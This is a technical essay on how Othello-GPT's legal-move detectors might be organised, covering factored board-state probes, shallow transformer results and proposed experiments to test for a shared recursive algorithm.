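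Suppose each of the 610 pattern neurons covers an arbitrary subset of the roughly 16 patterns for its square. Specifying the square takes about 6 bits and specifying the subset takes 16, so describing all the neurons takes about 13,400 bits. If every neuron covered one full direction, a short program would replace nearly all of that description. The 2024 post does not give the sizes of the pattern groups, so the true figure could be anywhere between these extremes.

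Othello's symmetry allows a direct test. Rotating the board by 180 degrees or reflecting it across either main diagonal leaves the starting position unchanged and takes C0 to F7, A2 or H5. Under random play, these four squares become legal equally often and through corresponding lines, so differences in the training distribution cannot explain differences between their detectors. If one neuron covers a full diagonal at C0 while three neurons divide up the matching diagonal at A2, the division is an accident of training, and a short program would need an exception for it. If the detectors match at all four squares, the list of rules is more regular than "bag of heuristics" suggests. The released decision trees would be enough for a first comparison, but none of the neuron studies reports one.

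Training networks on 6 by 6, 8 by 8 and 10 by 10 boards would come closer to testing the commenter's idea of a uniform family. Researchers could check whether one short description, with board size as its only variable, predicts the detectors in all three networks.

### Shared structure in the board record

The board record that the detectors read appears to be more regular than a list of unrelated directions. A linear probe has a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether a probe could build these directions from one set of vectors for squares and another for states, which they call colours.

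Their probe first turns the residual stream $x$ into a small matrix $B(x)$. It then scores the claim that square $s$ has state $c$ as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B(x)\, f_c,$$

where $r_s$ is the vector for the square and $f_c$ is the vector for the state. The same $f_{\text{mine}}$ serves every square, and the same $r_{\text{C0}}$ serves all three states of C0. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe was about 99% accurate with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Editing the board through this probe also changed the network's predictions as intended, with almost no errors.

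With 64 numbers per square, the probe could give every square its own independent slot, so its success would not be evidence of sharing. The relevant result is therefore the reduction from 64 to 52, which is modest. To check that this reduction reflected more than general redundancy, Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe with a standard method that ignores the division into squares and states. With the same number of parameters, that version was only 85% accurate, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%.

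The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. For each square with n neighbours, the researchers found the n most similar vectors. About 60% of these belonged to real neighbours, and most of the others lay on the same row, column or diagonal. The number of rows and columns between two squares predicted the similarity of their vectors with an R-squared of 0.54. The R-squared was 0.24 for a probe trained on the same boards but with random codes in place of the network's activations, so the game's statistics explain some of the pattern but not all of it.

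A general legality rule would need something like this factored encoding, with a way to represent "theirs" independently of the square and a way to relate each square to the next. But finding such an encoding does not show that the network has a general rule. Each neuron has fixed input weights, so even if the encoding were perfectly factored, one neuron could not run the same test at every square. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT uses the factored form, and they did not study its mechanisms. Chawla and colleagues found a board encoding that different rule variants share, but they did not examine the detectors that read it either.

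The nearest result on legality itself is indirect. *From States to Dynamics* found single directions that distinguish legal from illegal moves across the whole board, and also refitted the probes for individual squares. Those directions describe moves already played, so they do not show that the detectors for future moves have anything in common.

Factoring the detectors would be a better test. Researchers could write each detector's input weights in terms of relative position, such as "one step along the diagonal, theirs", and measure how well a single set of weights fits every square. Some agreement is inevitable, since detectors for the same kind of line must have the same signs. The relative strengths, thresholds and missing conditions could still differ, so comparing them would be more informative. Detectors with randomly exchanged strengths would provide a baseline.

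### Smaller and shallower networks

Lin and colleagues worried that Othello-GPT has enough capacity to learn many separate rules, and suggested that a smaller network might have to learn an algorithm instead. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu had already trained five networks with one to eight layers and one or eight attention heads per layer. The smallest, with one layer and one head, chose a legal move in 94.9% of 29,500 test predictions. The other four scored between 98.6% and 99.9%.

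Linear probes could read much of the board from the one-layer networks, but editing that representation did not steer their predictions as it did in deeper networks. The architecture would lead us to expect this, because anything the feed-forward block writes in a one-layer network goes straight to the output, and no later neuron can use it to check a line of discs. The network can therefore choose legal moves fairly well without first computing the whole board and then using it to check each move.

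That result makes shortcuts more plausible, but choosing one legal move is an easy test. The smallest network's error rate is still 5.1%, about 50 times that of the best network in the comparison. Rough rules seem to be enough to make most top choices legal, and greater depth removes most of the remaining errors.

Hazineh and colleagues found that a network with four layers and one head per layer responded to board edits much as the eight-layer network did, so using the board record does not require Othello-GPT's full size. They did not look for line detectors. Their experiments also do not test whether a lack of space forces rules to merge, because the networks, though shallow, were probably not narrow. With the usual 2,048 neurons per layer, even one feed-forward block has nearly seven neurons for each of the 304 detectors.

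Researchers would have to reduce the number of neurons per layer, especially in the later layers, to make it hard for the network to keep separate detectors. With fewer than 304 neurons available for legality, the network could not give each square and direction its own neuron. It would have to share intermediate results, spread detectors across overlapping groups of neurons or lose accuracy. Removing layers instead favours independent checks, because it makes step-by-step algorithms harder to run.

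One commenter suggested training a narrow network on a small, varied dataset and looking for grokking, in which a network that has memorized its data suddenly begins to generalize after much more training. Othello-GPT already generalizes to new games, so the usual sign of grokking would be missing. Researchers would instead have to repeat the census during training and check whether a common template replaces the irregular detectors.

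### Looking for an algorithm alongside the rules

The decision trees had an R-squared of 0.7 or less for 1,135 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. These neurons could in principle be part of a compact algorithm, since Singh and colleagues think they probably take part in computations that are more distributed or do not follow rules. But low scores have more ordinary explanations, such as lines that are too long to check with four tests and neurons that mix several functions.

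The neurons that a recursive algorithm needs would also tend to have high scores. On the example diagonal, the shared signal at D1 means "E2 is theirs and F3 is mine, or a longer line continues from there". A short tree can describe most of this, so such neurons would more likely be among the 913 with good trees than among the 1,135 without. The unexplained neurons could implement an unknown method, but their number is not evidence for a recursive algorithm.

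A first search could query Singh and colleagues' lookup tool for "E2 is theirs AND F3 is mine", with no condition on D1. A detector for the legality of D1 would not match, because it also requires D1 to be empty. A shared signal would match and should stay active whether D1 is empty or "theirs". The search would also return neurons with broad rules, such as "F3 is mine", and researchers would have to remove these neurons by checking boards without the line.

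The signal might instead be spread over many neurons. To find it, researchers could train a linear probe to detect the line on boards where D1 is occupied, then compare its accuracy with that of a linear classifier given the true state of every square. A linear probe can guess well from the states of the individual squares alone, so only accuracy higher than the classifier's would suggest that the network had combined the squares into a line signal.

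The decisive step would be to add the candidate signal to boards where the line is incomplete, without changing the recorded state of any square. On each board, E2 would be "theirs", F3 would be empty, and no other line would make the tested move legal.

| Tested move | State of C0 and D1 | Expected effect if the network reuses the signal |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | D1 empty | D1's score rises |
| C0 | C0 empty, D1 theirs | C0's score rises |
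| C0 | C0 empty, D1 mine | No rise for C0 |

A rise in the first two cases but not the third would show that the network uses one signal for both squares and combines it with the colour of D1, as the recursion requires. A separate detector for D1 would raise only D1's score. Researchers would then repeat the test at other squares, in other directions and at each layer from 3 to 7, because one shared signal could be a local coincidence. If every test were negative, that would count strongly against the recursion. A common template for each direction would still be possible, and comparing C0 with its three mirror squares would test that better.
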